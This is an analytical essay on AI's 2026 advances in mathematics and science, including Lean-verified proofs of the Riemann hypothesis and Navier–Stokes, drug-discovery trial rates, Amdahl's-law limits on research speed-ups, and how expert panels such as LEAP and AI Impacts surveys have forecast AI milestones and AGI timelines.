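In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, but had raised the share of these zeros proven to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said that the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". That was a reasonable reading of the mathematics, since even a guarantee for 99% of the zeros would not prove the hypothesis. But it was badly wrong as a guide to timing, because the proof came three months later.

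Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, recalls that at a dinner the night before the announcement, somebody guessed that AI would need "several more years". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week earlier, forecasters had still expected the proof in 2035.

According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search for a proof from a simpler mathematical setting to one where two ideas might combine, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Because an expert human was steering throughout, the proof isn't evidence that an AI would have found it alone.

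Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code, with a four-page note but no conventional paper. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the four checks that volunteers made over the following day:

- Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's standard library of mathematics.
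- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and all got the same raw proof file.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the code is exactly that vetted statement.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the raw proof. Two of them come with their own formal proof that they can't accept a false one.

The last check ran on an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original could not have interfered. A skilled referee may need months to check a long human proof and can still miss a mistake, whereas the volunteers had full confidence in this one within a day. However, Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) notes that nobody has yet written a complete explanation for human readers.

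### How often AI succeeds, and who understands the result

OpenAI's October release is more informative than a list of successes, because the company also gave the number of problems it tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts results for 372 of the 4,000 problems, or about 9%. OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372, which is roughly 234 problems, or 6% of those it tried. It claims only special cases for another 27% of the 372.

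These success rates are better than they may look, because the 4,000 were major open problems, and no human mathematician has ever solved 234 of those. Each result took about three hours of computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If each failure cost as much as a success, the total was between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 per result.

Some of these results are less secure than others. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen. Complete Lean certificates covered 42% of the problems, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original questions.

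Understanding takes longer than verification. The day after the release, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson and had worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for years, found its proof impossible to read without AI help. Moshkovitz's messages on Aaronson's blog *Shtetl-Optimized* (2026) also describe a "completely new bizarre code" at the centre of the proof, which counts against the idea that AI only recombines what people already know. Human experts have, however, gone through the Aaronson–Ambainis proof and understood it, Aaronson reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026).

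AI now seems to outdo mathematicians at proving many stated claims, though nobody can tell in advance which ones. There is much less evidence that it outdoes them at the rest of their job. People chose nearly all of these problems, and in the Navier–Stokes, Riemann and Cohen–Lenstra cases they also steered the work. In the Cohen–Lenstra case, for example, the mathematician Carlo Pagano guided agents that ran on an internal version of Google's Gemini 4, as Radar Digital reports in *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026).

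### Chemistry, biology and medicine

Outside mathematics, AI is often better at answering questions than at finishing research. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University, compares several tests:

| Test | Task | Best AI result | Human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChemBench | More than 2,700 chemistry questions | Above the average expert | Lower than the best models |
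| PHYBench | 500 original physics problems | 36.9% | 61.9% |
| PaperArena | Research tasks from start to finish | 38.8% | 83.5% |
| BixBench | Real-world analysis of biological data | About 17% | Not given |
| ReplicationBench | Reproducing whole astrophysics papers | Under 20% | Not given |

These scores are mostly from 2025 models. The PHYBench figure, for instance, is for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google has long since replaced. Given the rise in FrontierMath scores, it would be a mistake to treat the scores above as current in December 2026.

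The ChemBench and ReplicationBench results are more compatible than they might seem, because small error rates can compound over many steps. Suppose that reproducing a paper takes 20 steps, and a model gets each step right 92% of the time. A chemist would be impressed by 92% on single questions, but if the errors are independent and the model never catches one, it will reproduce only 19% of papers correctly. At 99% per step, it would reproduce 82%, so a modest gain in reliability could greatly raise a score like ReplicationBench's.

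AI systems have also begun to run experiments. ChemAgents, a robotic chemist from the University of Science and Technology of China and its partners, makes compounds and adjusts its own recipes under the control of a language model. StarWhisper Telescope plans observations for ten telescopes. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Charting AI's Role in Scientific Discovery* describes "self-driving" laboratories that go from hypothesis to experiment and back with little human help, but calls progress across the sciences "broad but shallow". Stanford HAI finds that few AI discoveries have been confirmed by experiment. Google's AI Co-Scientist proposes hypotheses and designs experiments, and its ideas have been validated in three areas of biomedicine.

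Drugs are the hardest test, since they have to work in patients. Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026) reported in July that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved any AI-discovered drug. The most encouraging candidate is rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's treatment for a disease that scars the lungs, which had positive mid-stage trial results in 2025. But ProMarket reports that Recursion, a prominent company, dropped its lead AI-discovered programme that same year because early signs of benefit did not hold up.

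A 2024 analysis in *Drug Discovery Today*, as summarised by the AI vendor IntuitionLabs, found that AI-discovered molecules had passed Phase I trials, which mainly test safety, 80 to 90% of the time. The historical average is about 40 to 65%. In Phase II, where researchers look for signs that a drug works, about 40% passed, which is close to the rate for other drugs.

Taken at face value, these rates mean that 32 to 36% of AI-discovered molecules get through both phases, compared with 16 to 26% of ordinary ones. That would be a gain, but all of it comes from Phase I. AI seems to have helped chemists design molecules that people can tolerate, but there is no sign yet that it has helped them choose effective ones. The sample is small, since only 67 of the 6,147 drugs then in development were AI-discovered.

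### Quick checks and slow ones

Much of the difference between these fields probably comes from how quickly and cheaply people can check an answer. Cheap checking helps to train AI, and it also makes unreliable systems useful. OpenAI's model failed on nine problems out of ten in October, but each failure cost perhaps a few hundred dollars and harmed nobody. A drug company could not test 4,000 molecules on patients in the hope that 372 would have some effect, because it would go bankrupt and no regulator would allow it.

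Weather forecasting suggests that AI's progress in a science depends more on how quickly results can be checked than on whether the science studies the physical world. Stanford HAI reports that in 2025 a single AI system, Aardvark Weather, replaced the whole traditional forecasting process, from raw observations to finished forecast. Another system, FourCastNet 3, produces a 60-day global forecast in under four minutes. Developers can check a forecast for tomorrow within a day, and they can test a new model on decades of past weather without waiting.

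Stanford HAI finds that AI's clearest breakthroughs have come in fields that already had large, well-organised collections of data, such as structural biology. Those collections took years of laboratory work, so in a sense people had done the slow checks in advance.

ReplicationBench fits this account less well. The work happens entirely on a computer, and the original paper supplies an answer to compare with, but models still scored under 20%. If quick checking explains AI's progress, scores on tests like this should rise fast, and a failure to rise could count as evidence against the account. The account also predicts slower progress in the parts of mathematics that nobody can check quickly, such as inventing new concepts, which mathematicians may need decades to evaluate.

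Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including AI research itself. For a forecast, how long a test takes matters as much as whether it gives a clear answer. Many tests in AI research take hours or days, while a clinical trial, which is also a definite test, takes years.

### The limit that slow steps impose

Suppose a research project takes ten years, with four spent on thinking, reading, designing and analysing, and six on physical trials. If AI did all the non-physical work instantly, the project would still take six years, a speed-up of 10 ÷ 6, or about 1.7 times.

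More generally, if a project takes T years, F of them fixed, and AI does the rest s times faster, the project speeds up by a factor of

T ÷ (F + (T − F) ÷ s).

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. However large s becomes, the speed-up can't exceed T ÷ F.

| Fixed physical work in a ten-year project | Speed-up if thinking is ten times faster | Speed-up if thinking is instant |
|---|---|---|
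| 6 months | 6.9 | 20 |
| 2 years | 3.6 | 5 |
| 6 years | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 9 years | 1.1 | 1.1 |

In the six-year case, an AI that thinks ten times faster than people would save nearly all the time that faster thinking can save. A superintelligence that thought instantly would save less than five additional months. Two forecasters could therefore disagree completely about takeoff and still give similar dates for a new medicine.

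The argument that laboratories set the pace is easy to overuse, because slow experiments limit the speed of one project, not the output of a whole field. If a company puts 20 drugs through six-year trials and two succeed, an AI that doubled the success rate by choosing better candidates would raise that to four, even though each trial would still take six years. The company could also run more trials at once if it had the money and the patients.

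The six years of trials might also shrink if AI could predict results well enough for regulators to accept shorter trials. If they took three years, instant thinking would make the project in the example 3.3 times faster. Several AI models released in 2025 are designed to predict how cells will respond to drugs, without the need for a laboratory experiment, but Stanford HAI says experiments are still needed to confirm their predictions. So forecasters who expect medicine to be transformed very quickly should say which slow steps will get shorter and why.

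### What experts expect for drugs and papers

In *Wave 2* (2025) of the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), experts, superforecasters and members of the public estimated what share of the sales of recently approved US drugs would come from AI-discovered drugs. The median expert gave 1.6% for 2027, 5% for 2030 and 25% for 2040. Superforecasters gave similar answers for 2027 and 2030 but 45% for 2040, although they are generally a little more cautious than the experts about AI. The public's estimate for 2040 was 15%.

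Experts also disagreed widely among themselves. For 2040, a quarter of them gave 10% or less and another quarter gave 50% or more.

Those with low forecasts stressed that approval usually takes over ten years, and one noted that no AI-discovered drug appeared to have started Phase III, the last and largest stage of trials. They doubted that success in Phase I would carry over to later phases, and thought the industry would be slow to change its methods. Those with high forecasts expected faster cycles of design and testing, simulations that simplify trials, and looser regulation. They argued that AI would be a standard tool at every drug company by 2040.

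The definition of "AI-discovered" could explain part of the spread. The question in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) covers drugs found with AI methods available after 2022. Some panelists read this broadly, while others wondered whether older statistical tools would count. If every company uses AI for some part of discovery, the share could approach 100% even if AI has not outdone any chemists.

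Sales can also mislead, because one drug can account for much of the total. Suppose AI discovered one of 50 recently approved drugs, and the other 49 each earn $500 million a year. The AI-discovered drug's share of sales is 2% if it earns the same amount, but 29% if it earns $10 billion. Some panelists raised their forecasts because of this possibility, while others replied that AI might mostly produce drugs for rare diseases, which would have small sales.

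The slow steps also make the 2040 figure less sensitive to AI progress. A drug that takes ten years to develop must start by 2028 to win approval in 2038. Even if superintelligence arrived in 2035, it could have little effect on sales in 2040 unless it also shortened the trials. The experts answered in August and September 2025, when they gave AI only a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2027. Their view of AI has probably changed since then, but clinical trials still take as long, so their drug forecasts may be less out of date than their mathematics forecasts.

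LEAP also asked what share of papers in physics, materials science and medicine would be "AI-engaged" in 2030, judging by their abstracts. The share was about 3% in 2022. Experts expected it to reach roughly 30%, with the middle half of their answers running from about 15% to 50%. The public expected about 21%.

Stanford HAI counts papers by a different method, so its figures are only roughly comparable. AI-related papers made up 6.8% of natural science publications in 2025, and their number grew 26% in a year. If the share kept growing at that rate, it would reach about 22% in 2030. It would have to grow 35% a year to reach 30% by then.

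Panelists with high forecasts pointed to the steep rise since 2015 and to the many uses of AI in medical imaging, particle physics and the search for new materials. Those with low forecasts expected resistance from older researchers and little use of AI in theoretical physics or in observational studies of patients. Several also expected AI to become so ordinary that authors would stop mentioning it in abstracts, just as they don't mention using a computer. The measured share could then stall even as AI took over more of the work.

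## What expert panels forecast, and how they have fared

The forecasts for drugs and papers came from LEAP, a panel whose members the Forecasting Research Institute has questioned about AI roughly once a month since June 2025. Most of the questions have deadlines and written criteria, so the answers can be checked. By December 2026, AI had passed the median expert's forecast on several questions about mathematics and coding, sometimes years early.

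### Who sits on the panel

Murphy and colleagues tried to recruit the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult. Of these, 339 completed at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 researchers in AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and a sample of the American public answer the same questions. Each survey has five or six questions and takes the median expert 44 minutes, while superforecasters spend 90 minutes on it and receive half the pay.

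Fewer than one in ten of the roughly 4,000 experts on the institute's lists took part, and those who did weren't typical. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which worry about advanced AI is common, made up 14% of the experts first invited but 28% of those who answered. Staff of the top AI companies made up 18% of those first invited but only 8% of those who answered. The institute corrects for this with weights. If effective altruism were the only imbalance, each respondent with such ties would get a weight of 0.5 and everyone else about 1.2. Murphy and colleagues found that the weights barely changed the results, which is reassuring about the traits they measured, but weights can't correct for traits nobody recorded, such as a low opinion of forecasting surveys.

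### Scoring and combining the answers

The institute offers prizes for accuracy, using scoring rules under which people do best by stating what they believe. The simplest is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who believes an event has a 20% chance can expect a score of 0.16 by saying 20%, about 0.18 by saying 5% and 0.25 by saying 50%.

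Nobody can score a forecast for 2040 yet, so Murphy and colleagues suggest identifying the most accurate short-term forecasters and then looking at their long-term forecasts.

The headline figure for most questions is the weighted median answer, so the "median expert" may be a different panelist on each question. To show the full spread of opinion, the institute also combines everyone's probabilities into one distribution. Suppose one expert expects a score of 20 and another expects 40, each with a standard deviation of 10. The combined distribution has a variance of 200, of which 100 comes from the experts' own uncertainty and 100 from their disagreement. The real panel had a similar split. Across the questions that allow the calculation, 49% of the variance came from uncertainty within each expert's forecast and 51% from disagreement between experts.

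### The Millennium Prize forecast

In August and September 2025, 277 experts surveyed by LEAP estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The median estimate was 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2040. The experts disagreed widely. For 2030, a quarter of them gave at least 50% and another quarter gave 10% or less.

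High forecasters often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that the company and a team of mathematicians were "close to solving" one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Later reports identified it as Navier–Stokes. Low forecasters mostly ignored the remark or dismissed it as corporate talk. One cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious. Fifteen months later, OpenAI's agents, not DeepMind's team, solved Navier–Stokes, about two months after the date Hassabis had suggested.

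The two sides also read test results differently. High forecasters saw AI's gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, as a sign that its ability was growing rapidly. Low forecasters replied that an olympiad problem can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take up a whole career. They also noted that AI was solving fewer than 10% of the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier. The distinction was sensible, but the harder problems took AI little extra time, since it saturated that tier and solved Navier–Stokes, a Millennium problem, in the same month.

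Many low forecasters thought AI would need "entirely new architectures" before it could invent the concepts such a proof requires. High forecasters expected ordinary improvements to language models to be enough, with help from proof checkers and human mathematicians. The 2026 proofs mostly support the high forecasters, and the Riemann proof came from a collaboration much like the one they described. One sceptical specialist wrote that AI could get new results by applying known techniques, which fairly describes how the Navier–Stokes agents built on a human strategy, but was wrong to add that top mathematicians would find such results very easy.

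Low forecasters also relied on the historical rate, because people had solved one of the seven problems in the 25 years since the prize began. If solutions arrive at random at that rate, the chance of another is about 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. The first two figures almost match the experts' medians, so the median forecast for this decade was about what one would get by assuming that mathematics would continue at its old pace and that AI would be involved in any solution.

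The historical rate depends on the starting date used. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, counts from when mathematicians first posed the problems, on average about 100 years ago. At the resulting rate of one solution in 700 problem-years, the chance that at least one of the remaining six is solved by the end of 2030 would be only about 4%.

### What counts as solved

LEAP's question resolves to "yes" only if the Clay Mathematics Institute credibly reports a solution and most of a panel of five mathematicians agree that AI's part in it was original, important and probably could not have been done without AI. If there is no such report, the question resolves to "no", even if a proof exists.

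Mayland explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that the Clay Institute won't consider a problem solved until a qualifying outlet has published the solution, at least two years have passed since publication, and mathematicians around the world generally accept it. The process took more than seven years for the Poincaré conjecture, the only problem solved before 2026.

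To count by the end of 2027, then, a solution had to appear by the end of 2025. Mayland gave this a 2% chance because of the prize rules, but gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040, both well above the experts' medians. Many other low forecasters noticed the same rule, but most of the panel probably didn't, because otherwise the median for 2027 would have been much closer to 2% than to 10%. The typical expert seems to have forecast when the mathematics would be solved, without allowing for the delay the rules impose.

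OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution on 8 September 2026. Even if that counts as qualifying publication, the two-year waiting period runs until September 2028. The 2027 question will therefore resolve to "no" unless the Clay Institute reports a solution before it can award the prize, even though AI had solved one Millennium problem and helped to solve another by November 2026. The 2030 question could resolve either way. Computer-checked proofs should speed up acceptance, but another seven-year wait would last until 2033.

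The institute also has to decide whether the Navier–Stokes proof answers the right question. Scientific American reported that the proof solves the problem as written, but that some mathematicians may see its use of an outside force as a loophole. The November proof, which needs no outside force, should weaken that objection.

The resolution matters a great deal to the forecasters' Brier scores:

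| Forecast for 2027 | Score if "yes" | Score if "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.96 | 0.0004 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The people who read the prize rules will probably beat the people who foresaw what AI would do.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes LEAP's ninth survey, held in May and June 2026. Experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered a halt to foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The order didn't count as restricting an initial release, because Anthropic had already released both models.

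### What one surprise can prove

Even if the 10% forecast for 2027 had been purely about mathematics and not the prize rules, it would not follow that the experts were badly calibrated. Forecasters are well calibrated if about one in ten of the events they give a 10% chance happen, and each time one does, the forecast will look like a mistake.

Testing a panel's calibration takes many questions. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events occurred, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Smaller sets of questions can also be informative. If a well-calibrated panel gives a 10% chance to each of 20 unrelated events, about two should happen, and six or more would happen only about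 1% of the time.

A single event is better evidence about which of two forecasters to trust. Suppose one gave it a 50% chance, the other gave it 10%, and it happened. Someone who had trusted them equally should then favour the first by five to one, because the first thought the event five times as likely. The Riemann proof shouldn't multiply the odds by five again, because much the same advance in AI lay behind both results.

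According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, superforecasters in a tournament run by the institute gave an average probability of 9.7% to the AI advances that later occurred, while experts gave 24.6%. These averages alone can't show whether the forecasters were too cautious, because they leave out the advances that didn't occur. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 10% to each of 100 events should see about ten happen, and will have given those ten an average of 10%. Questions about how high a score will go provide stronger evidence that panels are too cautious about AI, because those forecasts can miss in either direction.

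### Benchmarks that fell early

In LEAP's fourth survey, conducted in November and December 2025, experts forecast the best score AI would reach on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median forecast was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33%, more than double the forecast for 2026 and equal to the one for 2030.

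A reader commented that the hard section had only 15 problems, so each was worth almost seven percentage points. When LEAP asked the question, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 later solved five. The reader argued that AI as a whole had therefore improved less than the jump in the top score suggests, which is a good reason not to put much weight on the size of the experts' error. But the question was about the top score, and the experts had expected it to take five years to reach five problems.

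The other missed forecasts also underestimated AI. In LEAP's first survey, the median expert expected AI to score 75% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath by the end of 2030, and only 23% of experts expected 90% or more. AI has already saturated the harder fourth tier, so it has very probably beaten the forecast four years early. The institute had previously found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on the older tests MATH, MMLU and QuALITY.

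None of these scores measures research directly, but they suggest it would be reasonable to move the median expert's date for a technical milestone somewhat earlier. It is harder to judge how much earlier, especially for a milestone as broad as AGI.

### A 2050 forecast for AGI

LEAP's eighth survey, in April and May 2026, included its most direct question on AGI. As the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) explains, the system has to be commercially available and meet two conditions:

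- In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

Under this definition, the system only has to beat a very good professional, whereas TED-AI must match the very best. But the system has to do this in every such occupation, so the date depends on the hardest one. Like TED-AI, it could qualify without doing any laboratory work.

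The experts forecast when more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that such a system existed, rather than when it would exist. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this agreement would come before 2100. Assuming it does, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The experts' 50% chance of AGI by 2050 assumes that there will be agreement this century. Including the 20% chance of no agreement lowers it to 40% (80% of 50%). The chance then reaches 50% in about 2057, if it rises steadily between 2050 and 2065. This calculation is rough because it combines the medians of separate answers.

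The same survey asked about AI's time horizon, as measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. This is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that AI completes 80% of the time. The time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, already close to the forecasts for the end of the year.

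The experts' longer forecast, a time horizon of eight hours in 2030, looks odd beside this one. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 means doubling about every seven months, but going from 3.4 to eight hours in 2030 means doubling only every two and a half to three years. Perhaps they expected progress to slow abruptly in 2027, for reasons such as a shortage of money or computing power. It seems at least as likely that many of them answered each question without comparing it with the other. Superforecasters expected eight hours in 2028, which implies a much milder slowdown.

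Panelists' average estimates of AI's future importance have also risen since 2025. In its first and eighth surveys, LEAP asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a roughly logarithmic scale, where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These answers came before the proofs of autumn 2026, so the 2050 forecast may be out of date too.

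### If AI research becomes superhuman by 2030

LEAP's "rapid" progress scenario comes closest to AI outdoing scientists. In this scenario, by the end of 2030, autonomous AI researchers compress years of research into months or less and create bespoke cancer cures. The average expert's reported probability for it was 23%, but *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues that faulty wording makes this figure hard to interpret.

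The tenth survey, in June and July 2026, asked what would follow if the scenario came true. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and 1.65 million if it is slow. The three diseases killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. American life expectancy in 2100 would be 95 years with rapid progress and 85 with slow.

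So even if AI can do decades of research in a few years, the panel expects these three diseases to be killing half a million people a year two decades later. Many forecasters thought poverty and weak health systems, rather than a lack of treatments, would keep the number high. An expert can therefore expect AI to outdo scientists soon and still forecast only modest gains in public health.

### Why equally accurate forecasters differ on AGI

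Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress for 2025. These forecasters were very different from LEAP's panel. Most had heard about the survey through social media or a newsletter, and most of those with experience in AI had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Test | Best score when people forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
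|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

This is a good record, but OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the best scores to 24% on FrontierMath and 71.7% on SWE-Bench Verified. People who answered after that had less progress left to predict. Respondents also had to forecast only one year ahead, so the results don't prove that this group would have beaten LEAP's experts on a question about 2030.

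Epoch AI then compared the people who expected such machines by 2030 with those who expected them later. The first group tended to predict higher scores, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The second group did slightly better, by a margin that could easily be due to chance.

The result makes sense if the main dispute is over what the tests measure. Eli Lifland's median forecast for AGI was about 2031 at the time, while Ege Erdil has argued that it is several decades away. They disagree less about how fast scores will rise than about how much a high score means. RE-Bench, for example, was designed to track the automation of AI research, but its problems are self-contained and give quick feedback, while a researcher at an AI company works with millions of lines of code and on many tasks at once.

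Suppose two forecasters both expect AI to master every current test in 2027. One thinks the tests cover nearly everything a researcher does and that the rest will take two more years, so she expects AI to replace researchers in 2029. The other thinks the tests cover one of ten necessary abilities and that the other nine will take three years each, one after another, so he expects AI to replace researchers in 2054. If AI masters the tests in 2027, both will have been right about the tests, but that won't help anyone choose between their forecasts for replacing researchers, which are 25 years apart.

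This is a problem for the plan to use short-run accuracy as a guide to long-run forecasts. The plan can work only if the two camps disagree on the short-run questions, such as how much AI speeds up a company's research or how much customers will pay for AI. The 2025 survey had one question of this kind. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The forecast was too low partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure, but also because revenue grew about 4.8-fold in a year, when many respondents had assumed it would double or triple. By this measure, AI became useful faster than even a group with short timelines expected.

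The same group overestimated public concern, predicting that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when the figure was about 0.6%. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, sees a similar pattern in a well-known set of predictions by Daniel Kokotajlo, where the technical forecasts mostly held up and the political and cultural ones mostly didn't. Forecasters are thus most accurate on test scores, where people with short and long timelines largely agree, and less accurate on the real-world effects that could settle their disagreement.

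## How the wording of a question moves the date

The best evidence that wording alone can move a forecast comes from three surveys in which the research group AI Impacts randomly assigned AI researchers different versions of its questions. In 2023, researchers who read one version gave machines an even chance of outdoing people at everything by 2040, while those who read another put the date at 2116.

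### Every task or every occupation

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the 2016 survey, which contacted 1,634 people who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences and received 352 replies. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) describes the next two surveys, which had 738 respondents in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. In 2023, 15% of those contacted took part, which is fairly normal for a survey of this size. The invitation was vague about the subject to avoid attracting people with strong views on the future of AI.

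Most respondents were asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A smaller group was asked about "full automation of labour", which is reached when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The later surveys included instructions for both groups to ignore work where being human is an advantage, such as jury service, and to consider what would be feasible rather than what people would adopt.

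| Survey | Respondents (tasks, occupations) | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 259, 97 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 461, 202 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 1,714, 774 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

These dates are in the wrong order. An occupation is made up of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every occupation too. Somebody also has to fit a job's tasks together, but that is itself a task, and it's hard to see how it could explain a gap of 69 years.

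The two groups' questions differed in other ways. Only the people asked about tasks had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations first gave dates for four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher). They then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated, and gave a date for it. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the gap.

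The assumption about disruption probably explains little of the gap between the two groups. In 2023, the occupations group gave a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116, which suggests very roughly 15% by 2047. The tasks group gave 50% by 2047, assuming no disruption. For disruption alone to lower 50% to 15%, the researchers would have had to put the chance of some disaster for science within 24 years at 70% or more, which seems far too high.

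The warm-up questions look like a better explanation. Someone who has just tried to picture the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for all jobs than someone who has only read the words "every task". When the 2023 respondents named that job, they most often chose one in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the natural and social sciences (77). Many of them were therefore thinking about researchers, perhaps including themselves, just before they gave a date for all jobs.

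A stricter definition should give a later date. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 about the tasks that humans are paid to do. The median respondent gave AI an even chance of being able to automate 90% of these tasks within 25 years and 99% within 50. These answers are consistent, since the last few tasks may be by far the hardest. But a journalist looking for a date for "AI that can do human work" could take either 2043 or 2068 from the same survey.

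### The year of a chance, or the chance by a year

The AI Impacts surveys also contained a cleaner experiment. Half the respondents saw fixed probabilities, and wrote down how many years it would take for the chance of a milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half saw fixed years, and gave the chance that the milestone would arrive within 10, 20 and 50 years. (For high-level machine intelligence the last figure was 40 years, a mistake from the first survey that AI Impacts kept for the sake of consistency.)

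In 2023, the two forms produced dates 17 years apart, though both ask for points on the same curve and should agree. The 875 people who were given probabilities and asked for years put an even chance of high-level machine intelligence at 2040, while the 837 who were given years and asked for probabilities put it at 2057. Both groups saw the same definition, and people were assigned to them at random.

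Nobody knows which form gives more accurate forecasts, so AI Impacts combines them. It fits a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averages the curves with equal weight for the two forms, and finds the year in which the average reaches 50%. That year, 2047, is the survey's most quoted number, but it is a compromise between two groups and neither group gave it as its own forecast.

Grace and colleagues don't explain why fixed years produce later dates. Perhaps people avoid answers that feel extreme. If they are uncomfortable giving a high probability for 20 years from now, they would give a lower one, which makes the forecast later. When asked instead for the year with a 50% chance, they would avoid a remote year and pick a nearer one, which makes the forecast earlier.

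The survey had a third, indirect way of getting a date. Respondents said how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level ability the area had covered in that time. If an area covered a fifth of the distance in five years, it would need another 20 at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years. This is probably too long for those areas, since 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time there. It isn't clear how many areas would have to reach human level before AI could do everything.

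| What the 2023 survey asked about | Resulting date |
|---|---|
| Every task, with fixed probabilities | 2040 |
| The respondent's own area, at a constant pace | 2042 |
| Every task, both forms combined | 2047 |
| Every task, with fixed years | 2057 |
| Every occupation, both forms combined | 2116 |

Some respondents had no consistent view to report. In 2023, 206 of them gave at least one set of answers in which the chance of having reached a milestone fell as time passed, which is impossible. AI Impacts discarded those answers.

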